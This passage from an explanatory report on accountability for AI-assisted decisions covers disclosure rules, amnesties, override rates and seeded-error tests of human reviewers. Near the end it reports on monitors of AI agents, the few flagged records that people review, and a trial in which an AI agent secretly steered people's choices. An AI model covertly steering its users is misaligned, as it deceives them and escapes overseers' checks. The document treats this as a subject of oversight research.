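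It is better to separate the duty to explain a decision from the blame for what went wrong with it. The signatory should always have the duty to explain, and this includes finding out where the reasoning came from. Saying "I didn't know" should only be the start of her answer. How much blame she deserves depends on what she could have noticed and changed. In Ms Carver's case, the division might look like this:

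| Who | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Whether to ask the chatbot, check the file and tell Ruth | Passing off an unchecked answer as his own view |
| Ruth | Whether to read the evidence before signing | Approving a refusal that she hadn't checked |
| The agency's managers | Caseloads, training, and which AI tools staff could use | Making it normal or necessary to sign unread files |
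| The chatbot company | How well the chatbot reads documents, and what it tells users about errors | Failing to fix a recurring error after learning of it |

Holding one person responsible doesn't have to make another less responsible. Tom is responsible for his secrecy and Ruth for not reading the file, and neither failure lessens the other. Some of these judgments would change with the facts. If the physiotherapist had forgotten to record Ms Carver's rests, Ruth could have read the note carefully and still refused the claim, and she would deserve much less blame. If the managers had given her three minutes per case, they would deserve more of the blame.

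This approach is slower than blaming the signatory, and it can turn into an excuse for blaming nobody. To reduce that risk, the agency should give Ms Carver her benefit as soon as it is clear that the refusal was wrong, before working out whose fault it was.

The agency also needs Tom to say what happened, and he has the most to lose by doing so. American aviation regulators have long had a similar problem with pilots. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. The agency could similarly protect Tom if he promptly reported that a chatbot had misled him, but not if he had falsified the file or waited until someone found the conversation on his phone.

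## How to choose a disclosure rule

Protecting Tom when he reports a mistake helps only if he knows that he should report asking a chatbot. His agency could decide that he needn't declare AI use, because Ruth answers for the decision. It could make him declare any use, or only use that shaped the decision. It could log what he does instead of relying on him to declare it, or promise not to punish people who admit using AI. Courts, publishers and conferences have tried several of these rules, but hardly anyone has measured whether they improve decisions.

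### No declaration, because someone answers for the result

Judges in England and Wales work under the first kind of rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) makes judges "personally responsible" for material produced in their name. They are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but they must still read the underlying documents themselves and check any information from an AI tool before relying on it.

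The guidance was last updated in October 2025, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the new statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

The best argument for this rule is that judges have never had to say which paragraphs an assistant drafted. The parties get a reasoned judgment and can appeal if the reasoning is wrong, wherever it came from. A judge who doesn't have to declare AI use also avoids the loss of trust that declaring it tends to cause. And someone who has written "prepared with AI" at the top of a decision might feel a little less answerable for its mistakes.

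The argument depends heavily on the written reasons, which are weaker evidence of thought now that a chatbot can write them. A litigant who doesn't know that AI summarised the evidence has no reason to ask whether the summary left out a witness. Outsiders can't measure compliance, because a judge who skipped the documents may still write a judgment that looks careful.

Publishers in the EU have a similar exemption, with more conditions. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

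This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT points out that the amendment delaying the Act's high-risk rules did not change that date. Only companies adding machine-readable marks to the output of older AI systems had a grace period, until 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

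In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explained what counts as review. The reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Cursory approval doesn't count, and neither does merely having an editorial policy. If someone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility. A safety warning written by AI qualifies if a public official really checks it and approves it before it goes out.

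The rule allows a publisher to omit the label if it checks the text. But a reader who sees no label can't tell whether a person wrote the article, an editor checked it carefully, or an editor broke the law by approving it unread. To find out, a regulator would have to ask for evidence of the review. The rule is only four months old, and no regulator seems to have published figures on how well publishers follow it.

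### The two withdrawn court orders

In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after litigants pointed out errors, and both later said their staff had used AI.

The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that a law clerk for Henry Wingate in Mississippi used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file, and that a law school intern for Julien Neals in New Jersey used ChatGPT. FedScoop reported that the judges' orders contained misquotes and referred to parties who weren't in the cases. According to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), both judges told Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating, that the drafts had skipped their offices' usual review.

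Both judges were already answerable for their orders, but this didn't prevent the errors. A duty to declare AI use to the parties might not have helped in New Jersey either. Neals wrote that the intern had acted "without authorization, without disclosure" and against the policy of his chambers, and a judge can't declare AI use he doesn't know about. A court therefore also needs a rule about what staff tell the judge, whatever it decides to tell the public. The English guidance partly addresses this by advising judges to discuss AI use with their clerks and assistants.

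The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes the two judges' different remedies. Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, and staff must print and attach every case they cite. Neals put in writing a ban on clerks and interns using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review.

Wingate's remedy of printing cases can work even if a clerk hides their use of AI, because the clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist. Neals's extra reviews will probably do more good than his ban, which depends on people obeying it, and the intern had already ignored the earlier policy. Other judges and law professors thought Neals should have embraced the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

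The federal courts issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025. It advised judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to verify all AI-generated content independently, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). The courts never published the guidance, so litigants currently can't read it to check whether a judge followed it. Its contents became known through a letter to Grassley. A judicial task force had made 30 recommendations by September 2026 and may produce more over the following year.

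### Declare any use

Some judges are stricter with the people who appear before them. In June 2023, Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered parties to disclose if they had used AI "in any way" to prepare a filing, and to certify that they had checked every citation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed its own certificate later that year but dropped it in 2024.

Requiring writers to declare every use of AI means they don't have to decide which uses matter. Tom couldn't say that he thought his question too trivial to mention, and an investigator who found the conversation on his phone would have clear evidence of a breach. Readers could also judge for themselves what matters, and they may care about things the writer doesn't.

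A rule that requires staff to disclose any use of AI can cover nearly every decision, because AI is now part of search engines, word processors and email. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, its staff use AI in some way in 900 of them, and the AI shapes the result in 50. If everyone complies, 900 files will carry the same disclosure. An auditor who reads 20 of those will find, on average, 1.1 in which AI shaped the result. If she picks 20 at random from all 1,000, she will find an average of one, so the disclosures barely help her find the decisions that AI shaped.

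The citation check in Baylson's order is more useful because it requires the lawyer to do something that catches errors, and it would be just as useful if the order never mentioned AI.

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. If authors used one extensively and didn't say so, ICLR would reject their paper without reviewing it. The organisers used detection software to choose papers for a closer look. Because detectors make mistakes, the organisers would act only if a senior member of the reviewing team found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

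That protects innocent authors, but it also means that an author who hides extensive AI use and checks the references is unlikely to be caught. Although the written rule is meant to prevent concealment, the organisers will mostly catch authors who are careless. Their announcement didn't include the number of rejections, so readers can't tell from it how many authors complied.

### How many people comply

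Studies that compare declared AI use with estimates from detection software or word patterns find a very large gap. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that about 70% of 5,114 journals had a policy on AI, usually one requiring disclosure, but that AI-assisted writing grew about as much in those journals as in the rest. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use.

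The 76 papers are 0.1% of the total, but the compliance rate is higher because many authors used no AI and had nothing to disclose. If one author in ten had used it, the rate would be about 1%. Some of those who didn't disclose may have used AI only in ways their journal didn't require them to report. Even with generous allowances for this, most authors who should have disclosed almost certainly didn't.

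Newspapers also rarely disclose their use of AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. It flagged around 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found five disclosures of AI use.

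Detector error could explain part of the low disclosure rate. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 10 of the 100 flagged articles would be false alarms, and five disclosures among the other 90 would be a rate of 6%. If it wrongly flagged 5%, more than half of the 100 would be false alarms, but the rate would still be only about 11%. The finding that few newspapers disclose AI use therefore holds even if the detector is rather inaccurate. But a detector that inaccurate couldn't justify an accusation against one journalist, which is a good reason for ICLR to demand further evidence.

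Some newspapers may not require journalists to disclose their use of AI, so a missing disclosure isn't always a breach. However, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which 93.8% of news readers wanted journalists to disclose it.

These studies can't measure compliance with a rule about advice, because detectors identify AI-written text. Detectors would miss Tom, who put the chatbot's answer in his own words, and might flag Ruth, whose letter the approved assistant wrote after she had made up her mind.

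### Declare only what shaped the decision

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, recommended a narrower rule in October 2026. A witness of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Expert witnesses would make a similar declaration, with enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Lawyers wouldn't have to declare AI help with their written arguments, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them.

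The council has a sensible reason for treating lawyers and witnesses differently. A judge can test a legal argument by reading the cases it cites. A witness's account is valuable because it is what the witness remembers, and nobody can tell from reading the statement whether a chatbot supplied a detail.

The courts haven't yet turned these recommendations into rules, but a judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about AI use (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

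A narrow rule excludes trivial uses of AI. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), said that transcription and spell checking need no declaration. In the agency with 1,000 decisions, suppose staff declare only 20 of the 50 cases that AI shaped. An auditor who reads those 20 files will find AI's influence in every one, compared with about one in 20 under the broad rule. But she will have read only the files of staff who were candid. The other 30 cases are among the 980 unlabelled files, so she should spend some of her time there.

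The difficulty is deciding what "influenced" means. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers fear the term could cover even routine research and preparation. The person who used the AI also decides whether it influenced her, and she has an interest in the answer.

Fang and colleagues' experiment shows how much that could matter. In August 2025, they gave each of 727 Americans a short description of someone writing with AI, such as a job applicant or the author of a tutorial. Some participants took the writer's position and others the reader's, and everyone answered whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in four ways:

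- whether the writer could have produced similar work without AI;
- how much effort the writer put in;
- whether the writer steered the AI towards a clear goal or let it take the lead;
- how much of the AI's text ended up in the final version.

Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of finding disclosure necessary. For example, if 80% of readers found it necessary (odds of 4 to 1), about 45% of writers would.

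That gap varies. The 79.7% is a statistical model's estimate for cases where all four features are low, including how far the writer steered the AI. If the writer had a clear goal and the other features stayed low, the model's coefficients imply that writers' odds were only about 5% lower than readers'. In that case, readers cared less about disclosure and writers cared slightly more.

People disagreed most about the writer who let the AI take the lead, the closest case in the experiment to deference. Tom left the conclusion to the chatbot when he asked, "does Ms Carver qualify?" If the result carries over to offices, someone in his position will be especially unlikely to see a need to disclose, and Ms Carver will be especially likely to want disclosure. It is far from certain that the result carries over, because the participants were imagining cover letters, tutorials and stories, and nobody's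 benefits were at stake.

People were also more likely to want disclosure when the writer couldn't have done the work without AI or had used its text with few changes. The writer's effort made no measurable difference, so an agency shouldn't exempt staff from declaring AI use because they worked hard on the prompt.

A disclosure rule relies less on self-judgement if it has people report events. Someone who feels in charge is likely to answer "no" to "Did AI influence your decision?" Better questions would be "Had you reached a view before you asked the AI?" and "Does the file contain any fact that you got from AI and didn't check elsewhere?" People could still lie, but they would find it harder to give a wrong answer sincerely.

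### Log it automatically

Logging is appealing given the compliance figures, because it doesn't depend on staff to remember to disclose AI advice, judge whether they need to, or admit they relied on it. It also works when staff are in a hurry, which is when they are most likely to skip a form.

An organisation can only log the tools it controls. Rose reported that the English judiciary now restricts judges to approved AI tools, which makes central logging possible. The older guidance advises judges who use public chatbots to turn off the chat history where they can, so that the company can't train on their data and deletes the conversations after 30 days. This is good advice for protecting confidential information, but it leaves no record for an investigator who looks after the 30 days. An employer that wants both privacy and a record has to provide a tool whose logs it holds itself.

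Logging has no compliance rate to report, because the software records use automatically and people may switch to tools it doesn't cover. For example, it would miss any AI advice Tom got on his phone.

Logging also can't replace a declaration to the claimant. An auditor can open the log, so the auditor may not need a separate declaration, but Ms Carver won't see the log and may not know that it exists. If she needs to know about the AI to challenge her refusal, somebody still has to tell her.

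### Offer an amnesty

Severe penalties are a poor way to make people declare AI use that is hard to detect. Fang and Lee (2025) reviewed earlier research in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* and noted that some writers conceal AI use despite the threat of punishment, for example because they expect nobody to notice.

Organisations can try to raise the chance of detection, as ICML did when it hid instructions in papers and caught hundreds of reviewers. But these traps also have drawbacks. NeurIPS, another AI conference, used the same method in 2026. One of its reviewers, Sören Auer, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He later withdrew the objection, and argued that treating reviewers as suspects damages the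 trust that reviewing depends on. ICML's organisers reported overwhelming support for their use of the method.

An amnesty instead reduces the penalty for admitting undisclosed reliance on AI advice. It is the only one of these rules that can get people to disclose what they have already hidden, since someone who has kept quiet for a year won't start ticking a disclosure box if doing so exposes the past year's work.

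No one seems to have studied an amnesty for AI use, so the best evidence comes from amnesties in other areas. Between 2009 and 2018, the American tax agency let people with hidden foreign accounts come forward, pay what they owed with penalties, and generally avoid prosecution. More than 56,000 people came forward and paid $11.1 billion. About 18,000 did so in 2011, but only 600 in 2017.

Fear of discovery probably contributed a lot to the early rush, because a large Swiss bank had agreed in 2009 to hand over thousands of customers' names. Tom's agency has no such list. If he is confident that nobody will look at his phone, an amnesty protects him from something he doesn't expect to happen. It would work better just before the agency started logging or comparing files, with a deadline that staff believed.

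An amnesty also won't help people who think they have nothing to report unless it includes examples of what to report. If the agency repeats it every year, staff will learn to wait for the next one. It should protect employees from discipline but leave their decisions open to review. Tom might escape discipline for his question about Ms Carver, but the agency would still have to look at her claim again.

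### Five rules in one hospital

In another invented case, a large hospital has three free intensive care beds and nine requests from smaller hospitals. Software ranks the requests. A committee of three meets for 15 minutes, and its chair, Dr Hale, signs the final list. One member has privately asked a chatbot whether one patient, Mr Osei, would survive the journey. She tells the others that his chances are poor, without saying where she got this, and they refuse him a bed. Dr Lind, who is treating him at the smaller hospital, wants to know why he was refused.

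| Rule | What comes out | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| No declaration | Dr Hale's reasons for the refusal | It is quick, and Dr Lind has one person to question |
| Declare any use | The software's ranking and, if the member complies, the chatbot | Nobody has to judge which use mattered |
| Declare use that shaped the decision | The chatbot's estimate, if the member admits that it counted | Dr Lind can challenge the estimate itself |
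| Automatic logging | The ranking and every change to it, but not the chatbot | It works in a 15-minute meeting |
| Amnesty | Possibly the chatbot, some time later | The hospital may have no other way to learn about it |

The EU's labelling rule wouldn't help Dr Lind, wherever the hospital was. The Commission doesn't count internal texts or private professional correspondence as published, so nobody would have to label the list. The AI Act also contains a separate duty to tell people when a high-risk system assisted a decision. That duty might apply, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, but not until December 2027.

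The hospital should treat the software and the chatbot differently. The software ranks everyone, so doctors would learn nothing new from a line about it in each letter. It would be better to tell the smaller hospitals once that the software exists and which data it uses. Dr Lind could then notice that the software hadn't used that morning's blood test. The hospital should also log the ranking and the final order, so that an auditor can compare them without asking the committee for more paperwork.

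The doctor who used the chatbot needs to say so, and this is most useful before the committee decides. Saying "I got that from a chatbot" takes a few seconds. It gives another doctor a reason to ask what information the chatbot had about Mr Osei, and it tells Dr Hale something she needs to know before she signs. If the estimate still counts against him after that discussion, Dr Hale should tell Dr Lind where it came from.

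This will work only if the member doesn't expect her colleagues to think less of her for saying it. The hospital can promise not to discipline anyone who speaks up at the meeting, and reserve penalties for those who give a false source, but it can't control what colleagues think. Dr Hale could help by asking "where is that from?" about every survival estimate, whether or not she suspects a chatbot. A member who half-remembered a study from ten years ago would then have to say so too.

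Members might stop using chatbots and rely on memory instead, which may be worse. The hospital could reduce this risk by testing a tool for these questions and putting it in the meeting room, where everyone can see the answer and the software can log it. Members would then have less reason to use their phones, although a doctor who wanted an answer before the meeting might still use one.

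## How to test whether the human check catches errors

If a member of a hospital committee says she got an estimate from a chatbot, her colleagues know to question it, but they might still accept a wrong one. The hospital has to measure their catch rate, which is the share of wrong estimates they reject. Laws in many countries rely on this rate being high, but organisations seldom publish theirs.

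### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, court rulings and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 require that a person keep discretion over the result, and seven require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe enough to use.

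Agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to spot the bad predictions. Green thinks this is harder than making a prediction oneself. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people.

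Making oversight "meaningful" doesn't obviously fix this. The policies generally call for reviewers who can override the system, understand it and weigh all the evidence. Green argues that most officials can already override the system but tend to do it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces automation bias without removing it.

His best example of a policy that makes a doubtful system acceptable is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. There is no reason to use the score unless it is allowed to change some sentences, and if it is, the policy depends on judges noticing when the score is wrong. The court had little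 evidence that they do.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, supports Green. In its experiment, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

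In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of possible child neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This was possibly because they had other information about the family.

### The conditions for oversight to work

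The usual reply to Green is that oversight can work if reviewers have what they need. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say reviewers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and intentions that fit the job. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that review becomes a formality when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

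Two other frameworks are more practical. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates noticing a problem from being able to act on it. A reviewer may overlook the right information on her screen, notice it but misread it, or understand the problem but have no permission to act. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about software security, pairs each condition with something an auditor can measure. The table combines the two frameworks and adds a check on authority.

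| Condition | What the reviewer needs | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Longer than a competent person takes to do the review | Typical review time, and the length of the queue |
| Information | The evidence, and how uncertain the AI is | Missing items in a sample of decision records |
| Authority | Power to reject advice without harming her career | What happened after her last few rejections |
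| Independence | A view formed before she sees the AI's answer | How often she recorded one, and how often it differed |

Michael McDonald, whose name was on the cancelled humanities grants, would have failed the check on authority, because officials overruled him when he objected.

These conditions are sensible, but they don't refute Green. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no new experiment. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four areas, including hiring and air traffic control, by filling in a template that describes who oversees what. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding that risk before work starts is useful, but it doesn't show that either overseer would spot a bad recommendation.

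Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies with the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor could work through a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias, or watch reviewers work and count the errors they catch. The checklist is much cheaper, but an organisation could pass it even if its reviewers caught no errors.

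Green and his critics disagree, but both positions require someone to measure how well human oversight works. Green says how good oversight can get is an open empirical question. He suggests that agencies publish evidence that their reviewers can oversee the algorithm, then get public approval before using it. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

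### What an override rate can show

The easiest number to collect is the *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that a reviewer rejects. It can prove that oversight is weak but not that it is good.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrides 1% of the recommendations rejects ten. Even if all ten were wrong, she caught only 10% of the errors. In general, the share of errors caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the AI's error rate, which here is 1% ÷ 10%, or 10%.

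Now suppose a second reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturns 45 of the 900 sound recommendations. He overrides 105 cases, or 10.5%, which looks almost ideal for a system that is wrong 10% of the time. But 40 errors remain, and he has added 45 of his own, so the agency still issues 85 wrong decisions. His work has removed only 15. Other reviewers could have the same override rate and very different results:

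| Reviewer | Wrong advice rejected | Sound advice rejected | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 100 | 5 | 10.5% | 5 |
| The second reviewer | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 85 |
| Rejects cases at random | 11 | 94 | 10.5% | 183 |

These figures assume a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting wrong advice produces the right answer. They show why a high correction rate needn't mean good oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the same warning.

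A low override rate may be right if the AI is nearly always correct. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who overrides ten of those 1,000 has overturned at least nine sound ones. At that error rate, a reviewer who handles 200 cases has an 82% chance of never seeing an error. Ghanem's claim that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero "is not reviewing" is therefore too strong for small numbers of cases.

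A reviewer can also start doing harm as the AI improves. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *w* the share of sound recommendations she wrongly rejects. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

For the second reviewer, *c* is 60% and *w* is 5%, so he helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. Suppose a new version is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and his rates stay the same. He catches 12 errors but overturns 49 sound recommendations, which leaves 57 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if the AI had decided alone.

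This is consistent with a review of more than 100 studies, cited in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Adding people lowered performance where the AI was better than they were, but the combination did better where it wasn't. An agency should therefore repeat its tests after every major update to the AI. It should also count some kinds of error more heavily than others. For example, it may accept 49 unnecessary inspections to prevent 12 people from losing their homes.

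### Rates from real systems

Published figures tend to show people accepting nearly all of a system's advice. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers can overrule its scores but accept them about 95% of the time, according to *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, 2024). Whether that rate is worrying depends on how often the scores are wrong.

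Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, often ask the user's permission before they run a command. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, such as running a test, so even an attentive user would approve most of them. The share of dangerous commands that users approve would be a better measure of whether they catch errors.

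There is reason to suspect that this share is high too. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that some coding agents ask people to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available. Someone who doesn't understand the command at all can still click "approve". *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of how such agents fail, cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing defects that caused no visible problem, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

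Override rates also leave out cases the reviewers never see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week and people review about 50. If those 50 were a random sample, even perfect reviewers would catch only about one in 2,000 of the flagged problems. In practice, software filters the records first, so the share they catch depends heavily on how good the filter is.

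### Planting errors on purpose

An organisation can measure a catch rate directly by placing deliberately wrong recommendations, called *seeded errors*, among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. The method is old. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray screens, and that clinical laboratories must process test samples without being told what they contain.

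A small test can expose a very poor check. Suppose a reviewer catches none of 20 seeded errors. If her true catch rate is *c*, the chance that she misses all 20 is

(1 − *c*)²⁰.

The chance of her missing all 20 errors falls to 5% when her catch rate, *c*, is about 14%, and is lower at higher catch rates. So after 20 misses in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that her catch rate is below about 14%.

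It is harder to prove that a reviewer is good. One who catches all 20 planted errors has shown, at the same level of confidence, only that her catch rate is above 86%. One who catches 12 might have a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, a range too wide for comparing her with a colleague. An agency with 400 caseworkers could plant one error for each of them in a month. If they caught 60% of the errors, the margin of error for the agency's overall rate would be about 5 percentage points, although that rate could hide big differences between individuals.

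The agency also needs to count how often reviewers reject sound recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It should plant wrongful approvals as well as wrongful refusals, since a caseworker who worries about fraud may catch wrongful approvals but miss wrongful refusals.

People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched for targets in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A training day on which every second recommendation is wrong will therefore make reviewers look much better than they are day to day. People who suspect a test also behave differently, so Pistillo and colleagues think seeded errors probably overstate how well reviewers do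 in normal work.

No one has published even an overestimate of how often the people who review AI agents at the leading AI companies catch errors. Testers have planted failures to see what the companies' automatic monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable public test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They propose that companies report how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the reviewers, and how many flawed proposals from AI agents senior staff reject when making important decisions. In one trial they cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some would have chosen it anyway, but the figure is a good reason to test the reviewers.

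### Is it safe to plant errors in live work?

Suppose the benefits agency tests Ruth by secretly changing the recommendation on Ms Carver's real claim from "award" to "refuse", and Ruth approves the refusal. Ms Carver, who can barely walk, will lose her benefit unless someone stops the letter. Even if someone does, she will wait longer for her money.

The agency should instead invent a claimant or reuse a closed case with the names and dates changed. The case system should block payments and letters on every planted case, whatever the reviewer decides, and a second person should regularly check that the block works. Some live work isn't suitable for planted errors. The intensive care committee has 15 minutes to rank real patients, and a planted error could deprive a patient of a bed. Its members can practise on last year's requests.

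Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. Keeping the programme secret would be hard in a large office, and people who discovered it would have good reason to feel tricked. The agency should also say beforehand how it will use the results. If one miss can bring a reprimand, caseworkers will look for suspicious names and refer every odd file to their supervisors. One miss is also weak evidence about any reviewer. It would be fairer to publish results by team and offer help to a reviewer with a long run of misses, after checking whether her caseload gives her time to read the files.

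The practice takes some working time. At a rate of one planted case in 100, a caseworker who makes 200 decisions a year would review two extra cases. The test may also make her more attentive. Ghanem cites research in which experts became less vigilant when a machine was reliably right and more vigilant again when its reliability varied. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training people on cases where the AI is known to be wrong.

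### Checks that look independent and aren't

Organisations often add a second reviewer to important decisions. If each reviewer misses 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, 4% of errors (20% × 20%) will get past both, or about 40 in every 1,000 wrong recommendations.

Now suppose both reviewers ask the same chatbot without disclosing it and accept its answer. If the chatbot misses 20% of errors, both reviewers will miss nearly the same 20%, and about 200 errors will get through. If they do this on half of the cases, about 120 will get through. The agency still pays two people and sees two signatures. Because the paperwork implies a 4% miss rate, nobody has a reason to add a third check.

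Only hidden reliance causes this harm. If the reviewers had disclosed that they used the same chatbot, the agency could have counted them as one check and asked the second person to work from the original documents. The harm is greater if the reviewers consult the model that made the recommendation, because it may well repeat its mistake.

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on this kind of independence. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for police and border work where the law considers this disproportionate. Two officers could each verify a match separately but ask the same chatbot to compare the faces, which would make their checks less independent.

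Independence is never perfect, even without AI, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem adapts a formula from the 1980s, when engineers wanted to know whether separately written programs would fail together. Let *b* be the chance that the AI makes an error on a case, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. The share of all cases in which an error gets through is

average(*b* × *t*) = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*).

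The covariance measures how far the cases where the AI tends to err coincide with those where the reviewer tends to miss errors. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The AI is wrong on 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, an average of 10%. The reviewer would miss 10% of errors in the easy cases and 50% in the hard ones, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 3% as the share of cases with an undetected error, but the actual share is 4.6% because the AI makes most of its errors in the hard cases, where the reviewer is more likely to miss them.

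Dividing 4.6 by 3 gives about 1.5, which Ghanem calls the *coincident-failure ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer misses the AI's errors no more often than people's errors. To estimate the ratio, an organisation needs some test cases with errors the AI made, which someone has since discovered, and others with errors a person invented.

If Ruth uses a chatbot to help her check, it may easily spot a clumsy mistake that a trainer invented, so her score on those would be excellent. But it may miss the mistakes that the agency's own AI assistant makes, because the two systems learned from similar material. A reviewer who does much better on invented errors than on real ones may therefore be relying on a chatbot, although the real errors may also just be harder to spot.

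Using a chatbot from another company helps only partly. In studies that Ghanem cites, combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were fully independent, and more capable models made more similar mistakes. An agency can also track how often two reviewers disagree. If each independently misses 20% of wrong recommendations, they should disagree on 32% of them. If disagreement on planted errors suddenly drops towards zero while the catch rate stays the same, the reviewers have probably started consulting each other or the same AI.

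### The people who label data and rate answers

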